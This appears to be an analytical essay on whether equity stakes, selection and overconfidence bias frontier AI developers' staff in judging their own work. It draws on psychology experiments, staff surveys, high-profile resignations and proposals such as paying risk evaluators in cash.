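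For some staff, the strongest tie to their employer is a visa. A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B, a common work visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. Even with $30 million in vested shares, she could have to leave and take her children out of school.

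## Does that money distort what AI staff think of their own work?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A personal stake biases people's judgment when a question leaves room for interpretation.
2. Whether it is right to work on frontier AI leaves a great deal of room.
3. Staff at frontier AI developers have a very large stake in the answer.
4. Expertise and good intentions do not protect people from the bias.

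If all four premises hold, staff probably judge their own work more favourably, on average, than they would without the stake. This doesn't show that any one employee is biased, or that the work is wrong, since a biased person can still be right. No study seems to isolate the effect of equity on what AI staff believe, so the argument depends on how well each premise carries over from other settings.

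### From bargaining games to careers

The claim that a stake can bias judgment has the best support, because the researchers in the accident case assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant. The size of the bias is much less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner found a far smaller effect than the original experiment had, and Gächter and Riedl found almost none when their instructions included a standard of fairness. Most attempts to repeat the moral licensing studies failed. A sceptic can fairly say that nobody should use a field with this record to predict what engineers think of their careers, which none of these experiments examined.

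Even so, a small bias could matter to people who are nearly undecided, because it could change the mind of someone who is 55% sure, though not of someone who is 95% sure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was in that position. He left Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, after nearly seven years, and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he believes Anthropic does more good than harm, but is "less sure than I'd like to be".

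The ethics of working in frontier AI are open to interpretation, as a public exchange in September 2026 showed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Hubinger said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

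Coxon and Hubinger agree that the danger is grave, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Coxon accepts that his former colleagues see the danger clearly. He says they continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He does not think private companies should make that choice alone.

So shares don't necessarily make staff believe their product is safe. Hubinger named an alarming figure in public while Anthropic employed him. A bias could still affect the step from "this is dangerous" to "I should keep doing it", because that step depends on things nobody can check, such as what a rival would do. Coxon thinks he saw this happen. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. Similarly, in the Argentine experiment by Di Tella and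 colleagues, people thought worse of someone when they could take more from him. But staff could exaggerate their rivals' faults without any money at stake, and the rivals may really be as reckless as staff fear.

### Does more money matter to people who are already rich?

The typical Anthropic employee has a stake of around $10 million, but it may not have a large effect on their judgment. An employee who has already sold $10 million of shares can live comfortably without working again, and another million would change little for her. The richest staff may therefore have the least financial reason to deceive themselves.

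However, people can be biased without needing the money. Cancer doctors prescribed more of a company's drug after meals that mostly cost less than $35. The agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee. A sense of obligation or loyalty may have swayed both groups, and wealth does not remove those feelings.

This reply also weakens the argument about money. If small stakes are enough to bias people, then tens of millions of dollars may add little, and AI staff are no more suspect than a charity worker or professor who thinks well of her own career, or than critics of AI companies, some of whom earn their living by warning about AI. Singling out AI staff requires showing that the bias grows with the stake, and the evidence for that is thin. In Konow's review, people in simple bargaining games asked for almost the same share of $100 as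 of $10, and there are no experiments with millions.

In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Greg Brockman, now the company's president, wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same notes he worried that a promise to remain a non-profit would turn out to be a lie if the founders soon changed the structure. The notes became exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and OpenAI says that Musk's side took them out of context. They show that Brockman thought about his own wealth while making a decision of public importance. But he knew he was thinking about money, so the notes are poor evidence that it distorted his beliefs without his noticing.

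Many staff also plan to give much of their wealth away. In the comments under Carlsmith's post, one Anthropic employee says they have made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. The employee says the company matches donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half their equity, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter.

A pledge removes much of the selfish stake, but the donor still wants the share price to rise. Suppose an early employee holds $10 million of shares and pledges half. With the match, her charities would receive $20 million. If the price falls by 30%, and the match falls with it, she loses $1.5 million of what she meant to keep and her charities lose $6 million. The employee who made the pledge also believes that many colleagues used the proceeds of early share sales to exercise more options, partly because this could let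 them donate far more later. That would have tied their giving more closely to Anthropic's success.

A charitable stake may be harder to notice than a selfish one. Pronin and Kugler found that people check themselves for bias by searching their thoughts for a selfish motive, and an employee who hopes to spend the money on malaria nets will not find one. But no experiment described here tested whether a charitable stake biases people as much as a selfish one.

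### Expertise and good intentions

Moore and colleagues' auditors knew the accounting rules but still gave different answers depending on who had supposedly hired them, so expertise is not a reliable protection. The evidence on good intentions is more favourable to AI staff. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a small group of altruistic doctors seemed to resist industry payments. If AI developers attract unusually conscientious people, some of them may be like those doctors.

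Staff disagree about how much equity affects them. Another Anthropic employee with equity, also writing under Carlsmith's post, said they could hardly remember thinking about it while arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. A commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions. The employee agreed that outsiders should take this risk seriously, but remained sure that equity accounted for only a tiny part of their bias. They thought the larger pressures came from their social environment, a stable and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of having inside knowledge.

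An employee unaffected by money would say this, and so would one affected without knowing it. The agents in Moore and colleagues' study greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. But people with a strong bias blind spot usually deny other biases too, and this employee admitted several without being asked.

Social pressures could plausibly shape what staff think. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, describes how Amodei leads staff through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". A company that paid nobody in shares could have the same shared outlook. Agreement among its staff would then be evidence of their influence on one another, but little evidence of any effect of pay.

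### Believing first and joining later

AI staff may also approve of their work because they already approved of it before they applied. Nolan reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. Before they owned any shares, many of them presumably thought that a careful company at the frontier would do good. If a survey today found that they approved of Anthropic's work, the result would mostly reflect whom the company hired.

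Carlsmith's case shows how a written record can help separate a person's beliefs from their financial stake. He had published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, and he restated them in his post. The prospect of a job had not softened them. He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that no company has an adequate plan. He also thinks the benefits of developing superintelligence do not currently justify the risk.

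His case for joining is less protected from bias. He argues that Anthropic can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as testing for dangers and showing other companies good practice, and that his own work could do good even if the company did harm overall. He published these arguments after accepting the job, so we cannot tell from them what he would have concluded without the offer. He recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" and feared that working among people who think alike could change his views. But he would not promise to resist every change of mind, since he might learn something true.

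Selection and bias can also work together. A recruit usually weighs the case for joining with an offer already in hand, like the advisers who saw their commission before assessing the investments. The company may later change, and she then has to decide whether it is still the one she believed in. Even if she joined for good reasons, a financial stake could lead her to check bad news about the company more strictly than good news.

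Some people who once shared the early employees' outlook now judge Anthropic very differently. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day the company listed, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. If the two groups started with similar beliefs and only one acquired shares, bias among shareholders could explain the disagreement. But the outsiders see less of what happens inside the company, they have their own friends and reputations to protect, and those who distrusted Anthropic from the beginning never applied to work there. The disagreement is therefore only weak evidence of shareholder bias.

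### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

The largest set of direct answers from AI staff comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 asked its employees and a sample of US adults mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff, about a quarter of the workforce, and 10,980 US adults.

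| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% (those with jobs) |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

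Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. They differed most about the future, where nobody can yet prove the staff wrong. A self-serving bias would produce this pattern, because fast progress should make Anthropic more valuable, so staff may want to believe in it.

Selection would produce the same pattern, since people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join a company that builds it. Knowledge gained on the job would also produce it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. People who have watched their own jobs change that fast have reason to expect more change, even if they agree with outsiders about what AI can do now.

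The comparison is less exact because the public could answer "don't know" and staff could not, though staff could skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out, so 39% is a share of those with an opinion. Nobody knows whether the employees who answered were more enthusiastic than those who did not.

In a second poll in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%. The public may have been catching up with what staff already knew, but a five-point rise in a month is weak evidence of that. The optimism also isn't limited to one company. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed surveys that found a "night and day" gap between the public and AI experts. Anthropic shares cannot explain the optimism of experts who own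 none, though most of them have built careers on AI.

The survey covered AI's capabilities, its adoption, its autonomy, the time it saves and how easily displaced workers find new jobs, but not whether the work is justified. It is also unclear which answers would flatter the staff, because rapid progress makes their shares more valuable but brings the dangers closer. Staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong as among the public. One might have expected people defending their industry to deny that link.

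### Joining, staying and leaving

People's sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements. Mills reports that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, and that its staff have to stay six months before any equity vests. He left with none of Anthropic's shares but still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. He therefore had nothing to gain from praising Anthropic, and he stood to lose if his warnings hurt OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was that pressure to race would eventually force companies to do so.

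David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He thinks this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

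Robinson's resignation is consistent with two explanations. His stake may have delayed his conclusion by three years, or he may have changed his mind when the evidence changed.

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he writes that working at such a company brings "both overt and subtle conflicts of interest". One of his principles is that people with vast amounts of money or power at stake should not make high-risk decisions alone. He also thinks that people who have spent years building something and making it safe struggle to think critically about how it could go wrong. On that view, even safety researchers who have given away all their shares have a conflict of interest.

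He designed his principles to work even when the person applying them is biased. He would write down in advance the conditions for leaving a race, and he would not accept a risky action if its estimated benefits were only 1.1 times its costs, though ten times might be enough. He also wrote out his principles before reading Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, so that he could see where the two conflicted. Rabin similarly recommended thinking through a principle before learning which answer one will want.

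Saunders also describes staff arguing against their employer's commercial interest. The first draft of OpenAI's rules for dangerous models did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated a critical risk. Saunders and several colleagues pressed the company to commit to not releasing such models until the risk had been reduced, and it agreed. If equity had determined their opinions, they would have had no reason to object. He adds that many or all of those who spoke up have since left.

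That last point limits what anyone can learn from the people who remain. If staff who judge the work unfavourably resign, those who stay will look more and more satisfied as a group, even if nobody's opinion changes. People who leave have a stake too, because someone who has given up a fortune has a reason to believe that doing so was right. A handful of resignations among thousands of employees shows that equity does not decide everyone's opinion, but not how many others would have left if they had been paid differently.

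### A comparison that would isolate the effect

The cleanest test would be for an AI developer to randomly assign new staff to be paid in either cash or shares of equal value. A year later, researchers would survey both groups anonymously about their work. On average, the groups would have joined with the same beliefs and learned the same things on the job, so selection and inside knowledge could not explain a difference in their answers. If the staff with shares judged the work more favourably, equity would be the likely cause. If the answers matched, equity would probably not be the problem, though salaries, friendships and professional standing still could be.

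Letting staff choose their own form of pay would spoil the test, because people who doubted the company would probably choose cash. Few companies would leave pay to chance, but researchers could use differences that already exist:

- **Date of hiring.** Two engineers hired a few weeks apart, just before and just after a jump in the company's valuation, may do the same job with very different amounts of wealth. Comparing many such pairs would show whether the richer ones thought better of the work.
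- **Sales of shares.** Researchers could follow the same employees as they sold, as Carey and colleagues followed doctors before and after a meal. The difficulty is that some people may sell because they have already lost faith in the company.

The questions would need to be about the work itself. Researchers could describe a decision, such as releasing a model after a worrying test result, and tell half of each group that their own company made it and the other half that a competitor did. If staff excused the decision more readily when they believed their own company had made it, that would show loyalty. A larger difference among staff with more shares would point to the influence of money.

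The test could be done with a practical number of people. Suppose 90% of staff with large holdings said their work was justified, compared with 85% of otherwise similar staff with small holdings. Researchers would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Anthropic's August survey had 1,334 respondents, which is almost enough.

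## Do insiders overestimate the good they do from within?

An employee who owned no shares could still be wrong about how much good she does, and the argument from influence depends on her getting this right. Let *p* be the chance that her presence improves an important decision, *B* the good that the improvement would do, and *H* the harm that her work contributes. If only consequences matter, she is right to stay when

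*p* × *B* > *H*

Suppose the benefit *B* is 100 and the harm *H* is 2, in the same units. A 3% chance of improving the decision is worth 3, which outweighs the harm, so she should stay. A 1% chance is worth 1, so she should leave. The break-even point is 2%, but she is unlikely to learn from experience which side of it she is on, because she would fail about 97 times in 100 with a 3% chance and 99 times with a 1% chance.

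She also has to count what would happen without her. If her replacement would have a 2% chance of improving the same decision, she adds one percentage point, not three. The replaceability argument reduces her harm in the same way, from 2 to 0.5 if the replacement would do three-quarters of it. With both corrections she should still stay, by 1 to 0.5, but she has to count the replacement when working out her influence as well as her harm.

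Employees who leave can also do useful work elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. If such work were worth 1.5 on the same scale, an employee with a 3% chance and a harm of 2 should leave, because staying is worth only 1.

### Credit, control and predicted virtue

People usually overrate their part in joint work, which psychologists call overclaiming. Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979) asked 37 married couples to estimate separately how much of each of 20 activities, such as making breakfast, each partner was responsible for. In 27 couples, the two partners' shares added up to more than the whole. The most likely cause is memory rather than vanity, since the spouses also overclaimed blame for quarrels.

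Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley (2016) found that overclaiming increases with group size, apparently because people thinking about their own share forget how many others there are. In earlier work by Caruso, Epley and Max Bazerman, business students' estimates of their own shares of a study group's work added up to about 140%. The total fell to about 120% when students first thought about each of the other members.

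A share of the credit is different from a chance of changing the outcome, but a similar check works for both. Suppose 200 safety staff each believe they have a 3% chance of being the person who stops a dangerous release, and one good objection would be enough to stop it. If two people object, neither is decisive, because the other's objection would have been enough. At most one person can be decisive, so the 200 chances can't add up to more than 100%, and their average can't exceed 0.5%, well below the 2% break-even point. This limit doesn't apply if several people must refuse together to stop the release, because then each of them can be decisive.

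The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence something that is up to chance. In Ellen Langer's best-known experiment (1975), office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When a colleague later offered to buy the tickets, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

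Later work has been less clear. Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto (2016) let people choose lotteries or carry out the draw themselves, for real money, and found no illusion of control in either their choices or their beliefs. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore (2011) varied how much control people had over a task, and found that participants overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. If this holds in companies, a junior researcher among thousands probably overestimates her influence, while a head of safety who can delay a release may underestimate his.

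The argument from influence also requires an insider to predict her own behavior, since she does no good by staying unless she speaks up when it matters. In Epley and David Dunning (2000), 83% of students said they would buy at least one daffodil at an upcoming charity sale, and on average the students expected 56% of their peers to do so. Only 43% bought one, so the students predicted their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. An employee wondering whether she would oppose a reckless release could therefore start with how often colleagues in her position have opposed one. Defying an employer is a much more serious act than buying a flower, but that hardly makes it easier to predict.

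### When people underestimate their influence

Vanessa Bohns, a social psychologist at Cornell, has spent years documenting the opposite error, in which people underestimate their influence over others. In a 2008 study she published with Francis Flynn, under the name Vanessa Lake, students had to get five strangers to fill in a questionnaire. They expected to ask about 20 people and needed to ask only about 10. Students also underestimated their influence when the request was unethical. In a 2014 study by Bohns, Mahdi Roghanizad and Amy Xu, students asked strangers to write "pickle" in a library book, supposedly as a prank. They expected about 28% to agree, and about 64% did.

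Bohns's explanation is that people who ask for something think about the burden of saying yes and overlook how awkward it is to say no. So an insider is most likely to underestimate her influence when she asks someone in person for something small, such as another week of testing or a paragraph in a report. She is more likely to overestimate it when the outcome depends on many people she will never meet, or on competition between companies. A chief executive deciding whether to give up a lead over a rival has much better reasons to refuse than a stranger asked for a favor in a library.

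Bohns's findings also apply to the harm. If people influence others more than they realize, a respected safety researcher who stays may persuade colleagues to stay too, or reassure people outside, without noticing. She would then be underestimating *H* as well as *p*. This is an inference, since none of the experiments involved careers.

### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asks why able, well-meaning officials who doubted the war did so little to stop it.

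Part of his answer is the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable possession is his reputation for being effective, a mixture of training, style and connections. Opposing the mainstream uses it up. So he gives way on today's issue to keep his influence for a later one, then reasons the same way when that issue arrives. Resigning seems even worse to him, because he would lose his small chance of preventing a few bad things.

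Staying quiet now to keep influence for later can make sense. Suppose an official who speaks up has a 2% chance of changing today's decision, but will have only a 1% chance next time because he has annoyed people. If he stays quiet, his chance next time is 3%. The two plans are equally good if the decisions matter equally and he is certain to speak next time. If there is only an even chance that he will speak next time, his chances add up to 2.5% if he speaks now and 1.5% if he stays quiet. Epley and Dunning's results with students suggest that he will overestimate how likely he is to speak next time.

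Even officials who objected could end up posing no threat to the policy, a process Thomson calls the domestication of dissenters. Once George Ball, the undersecretary of state, had expressed doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked for his views from time to time, and the escalation went on. Thomson supposes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given him a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits he enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

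The government also gave the doubters the job of soothing the war's critics, because they understood those critics. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark at the end of the title.

This is one official's recollection, and he could not know what would have happened if the doubters had behaved differently. He acknowledges that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. His account does show that feeling heard is poor evidence of having influence. An AI company's safety staff may be in a similar position if managers welcome their objections and then release models on schedule.

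### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. But voice is strongest when the organisation's leaders know the speaker might leave. An official dissenter like Ball has in effect promised to stay, so his colleagues can predict what he will say and discount it.

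Hirschman also saw how loyalty can go wrong in an organisation that harms people outside it. If the organisation starts a disastrous war, a member will suffer the results whether or not he leaves. And the worse the organisation becomes, the more he feels that he must stay to prevent something worse still. A staff member at an AI company who thinks AI might kill everyone has the strongest version of this reason to stay. If every new danger makes her more convinced that the company needs her, bad news will never lead her to resign.

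AI researchers can threaten to resign more credibly than Ball could. Few people can do their jobs, and rival companies want to hire them. Unvested shares weaken the threat, because the company knows what researchers would lose by quitting.

### Insiders who changed a decision

The best example in favour of waiting also comes from the Vietnam War. In July 1965 Clark Clifford, an unofficial adviser to Johnson, argued privately against sending large numbers of troops. He lost the argument and then supported the war. When he became defence secretary in March 1968, the generals wanted about 206,000 more men. Clifford questioned them closely, found that they could not say when or how the war would end, and pressed Johnson to change course. On 31 March Johnson cut back the bombing and offered talks.

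An open critic would probably never have got the job. But events also helped Clifford. A large communist offensive that winter had shaken public support, and Johnson had nearly lost a primary election. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since Clifford's first objection, and American troops did not leave until 1973.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But other contractors took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the pledge.

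AI staff won their most complete victory in November 2023, though it had little to do with caution. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within five days. The staff had the credible threat of exit that Hirschman thought voice needs. But the crisis had also put in doubt their upcoming share sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, so the episode is better evidence of their power than of how they would use it against their own interests.

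Expertise without such a threat often fails. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against flying because the cold might stop a seal from working. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. At OpenAI, Jan Leike co-led a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

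We can't estimate *p* from these cases, because the famous ones are known for their outcomes and nobody records the objections that an organisation quietly accepted or ignored. An employee can learn slightly more from her own record. If she had a 20% chance each time she tried to change a decision, ten failures in a row would happen only about 11% of the time, so that record would give her good reason to doubt that her influence is that large. If she had a 3% chance, ten failures would happen 74% of the time, and she could learn almost nothing from the record.

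### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Suppose, though, that every employee is conscientious and judges her own influence correctly. The company may still behave recklessly.

One reason is financial. A company that goes bankrupt is worth nothing to its shareholders, and neither is one that destroys the world. Judged by money alone, a company facing bankruptcy should therefore accept a risk of catastrophe if it gives the company any chance of survival. The people who work there may hate that choice, but ordinary management can lead them to it without anyone planning it:

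- **Hiring.** Applicants who think the work is indefensible don't apply, and managers prefer people who seem enthusiastic.
- **Promotion and budgets.** Staff who keep objecting get fewer people and less computing power, and many leave of their own accord.
- **Division of knowledge.** Few people see the whole picture, so each can assume that somebody else has checked the worrying part.

Thomson saw something like the first two in Washington, where "can-do guys" replaced specialists who had grown pessimistic about the war.

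Insiders also face a coordination problem. A project might depend on ten engineers who all wish it would stop. If one refuses to work, she loses her job and delays the project by only a month, because the company replaces her. If all ten refused on the same day, the project might end. But each can reason correctly that refusing alone would achieve little, so they all keep working and the project continues.

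This argument shows what can happen, but it could be wrong about any particular company. Critics can also make it impossible to refute by explaining away every sign of good conduct with a subtler mechanism. And if most staff aren't very worried, as in many industries, no mechanism is needed to explain why they carry on.

In the main reply, *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that companies can reduce the danger by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when something looks risky, but only if they have a lead over their competitors and some market power. He thinks that if the most careful companies stopped, the others would catch up and take greater risks. Decker's post includes an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI start-up, and he promises that the sponsorship does not affect his views.

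The reply also assumes that the company is more careful than those that would take its place and that it will spend its lead on safety. Staff are badly placed to judge whether their company is more careful. At each leading developer, many people believe that their own company would use power better than its rivals. The companies can't all be better than the average of their rivals, so some of these people must be wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the same reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that an openly nationalist plan to win the AI race amounts to the same thing as a thoughtful plan for careful companies to get ahead and then work on safety, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys".

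### Bengio's call to leave

In an open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to resign. He begins by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made that too difficult.

He grants that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the claim that each company must win because only it would deploy the technology morally.

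Bengio has a stake too. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that what it lacks is time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Because he is recruiting, he too could be overestimating what people would achieve by joining him, though that doesn't make his reasons any better or worse.

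The blogger Scott Alexander has made the fullest case against a general duty to resign. He coined "SURA" (stop unilaterally, raise awareness) for the view that safety-minded people and companies should stop even if others continue. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises and disputes his reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander argues that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. He thinks humanity's chances would then depend largely on whether the companies in the race contain people who take the danger seriously, so a campaign to get those people out would reduce those chances. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is an agreement to pause among all companies and governments, and his second is one among the most safety-minded companies.

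Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that this reliance on a fallback is Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that some people need to prepare for a race without a pause, but he doesn't think it follows that any particular employee should be one of them, and he suggests a few more resignations might even improve the companies' conduct. He also holds that helping to build something that might kill everyone requires a very good reason. For people who think such work is simply wrong, no value of *p* in the sum at the start of this section would be high enough to justify it.

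Bengio and Alexander both accept the calculation but mostly focus on different parts of it. Bengio thinks *p* is small because commercial pressure defeats safety staff. Alexander thinks *B* is enormous if the race continues. Both could be right, in which case the answer for a given employee would depend on her job. A researcher whose method makes every later model easier to control has a much better case than one who writes evaluations that nobody acts on.

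The choice is also less free than this suggests. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that the AI safety field pulls people towards working with the companies and away from publicly opposing them. Funders have favoured the first approach, young researchers want mentors at the leading developers, and some apply to safety fellowships mainly as a quick route to a job at one. If he is right, more people will find the case for working inside convincing than its merits justify. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take over, and continuing, which risks taking part in enormous harm.

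Leaving can itself be a way of speaking out. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned in September 2026, attention to AI risk surged and the heads of leading companies called for a slowdown. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) attributes the difference this time to key staff still at Anthropic, who publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. So part of the effect may have come from people who stayed. Several other events were also pushing in the same direction at the time.

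One of those events was a letter that staff at the leading companies had published that July. It had 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026). They wanted society to have the option of taking more time to deal with the risks. Fortune (2026) describes a request for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Such tools would address the engineers' problem of refusing alone, and they don't depend on anyone's belief that her own employer is the good one.

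## Would different pay or outside judges remove the conflict?

An employee cannot find her own bias by examining her conscience, so several people have proposed removing its causes. Some want AI companies to change how they pay staff, and others want outsiders to judge the risk.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. Those people could therefore lose a lot of money by warning that a model is unsafe. The simplest proposal is to pay them in cash. It comes from *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

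Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would cost a large developer little. One commenter put a mid-level engineer's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost about $600 million a year for a thousand engineers, but only about $30 million for 50 evaluators.

Deciding whom to pay in cash is harder, because executives who can overrule an evaluator hold far more shares than she does. Even with a cash salary, she may own shares from earlier years, and at a listed company she could buy more unless her contract forbade it.

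Another commenter objected that evaluators should have as much to lose as their colleagues, because a warning is more convincing when the person giving it loses something by doing so. Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic before his shares vested is an example. Mills quotes him as saying he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

But outsiders also need to know how to interpret it when an evaluator gives no warning. Suppose 10 of every 100 releases are dangerous, and that owning shares makes evaluators slower to object. The numbers below are invented.

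| | Evaluators with shares | Evaluators on cash salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases they flag | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Safe releases they flag | 2 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Chance that a flagged release is dangerous | 67% | 47% |
| Chance that an unflagged release is dangerous | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The evaluators with shares need more convincing before they give a warning, so their warnings are more likely to be right. But they miss six dangerous releases, while the others miss two. AI companies mostly report that risk is low, so the last row matters more often than the one above it.

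The same commenter worried that colleagues would see evaluators on different pay as outsiders and take their warnings less seriously. Someone replied that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that an evaluator's popularity makes no difference. The first commenter agreed in principle but did not expect companies to manage it, and still thought they should pay evaluators in cash. European banking law is a partial precedent, since it requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff for doing their own jobs well, whatever the results of the business they check.

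An evaluator paid in cash also has something to lose. According to Fore, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026. Suppose an evaluator earns $900,000 a year in cash and could earn $400,000 elsewhere. If an unwelcome report adds five percentage points to her chance of losing three years in the job, it costs her $75,000 on average. The evaluator with $10 million in shares had an expected loss of $150,000 from arguing for a delay, counting only the fall in the share price. Paying that evaluator in cash would reduce her stake, and a company could reduce it further by guaranteeing several years' pay to any evaluator it dismisses.

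### Selling the shares or stepping aside

American law deals with similar conflicts by making it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings. Officials usually have to sell the investment or recuse themselves, which means leaving the matter to someone else.

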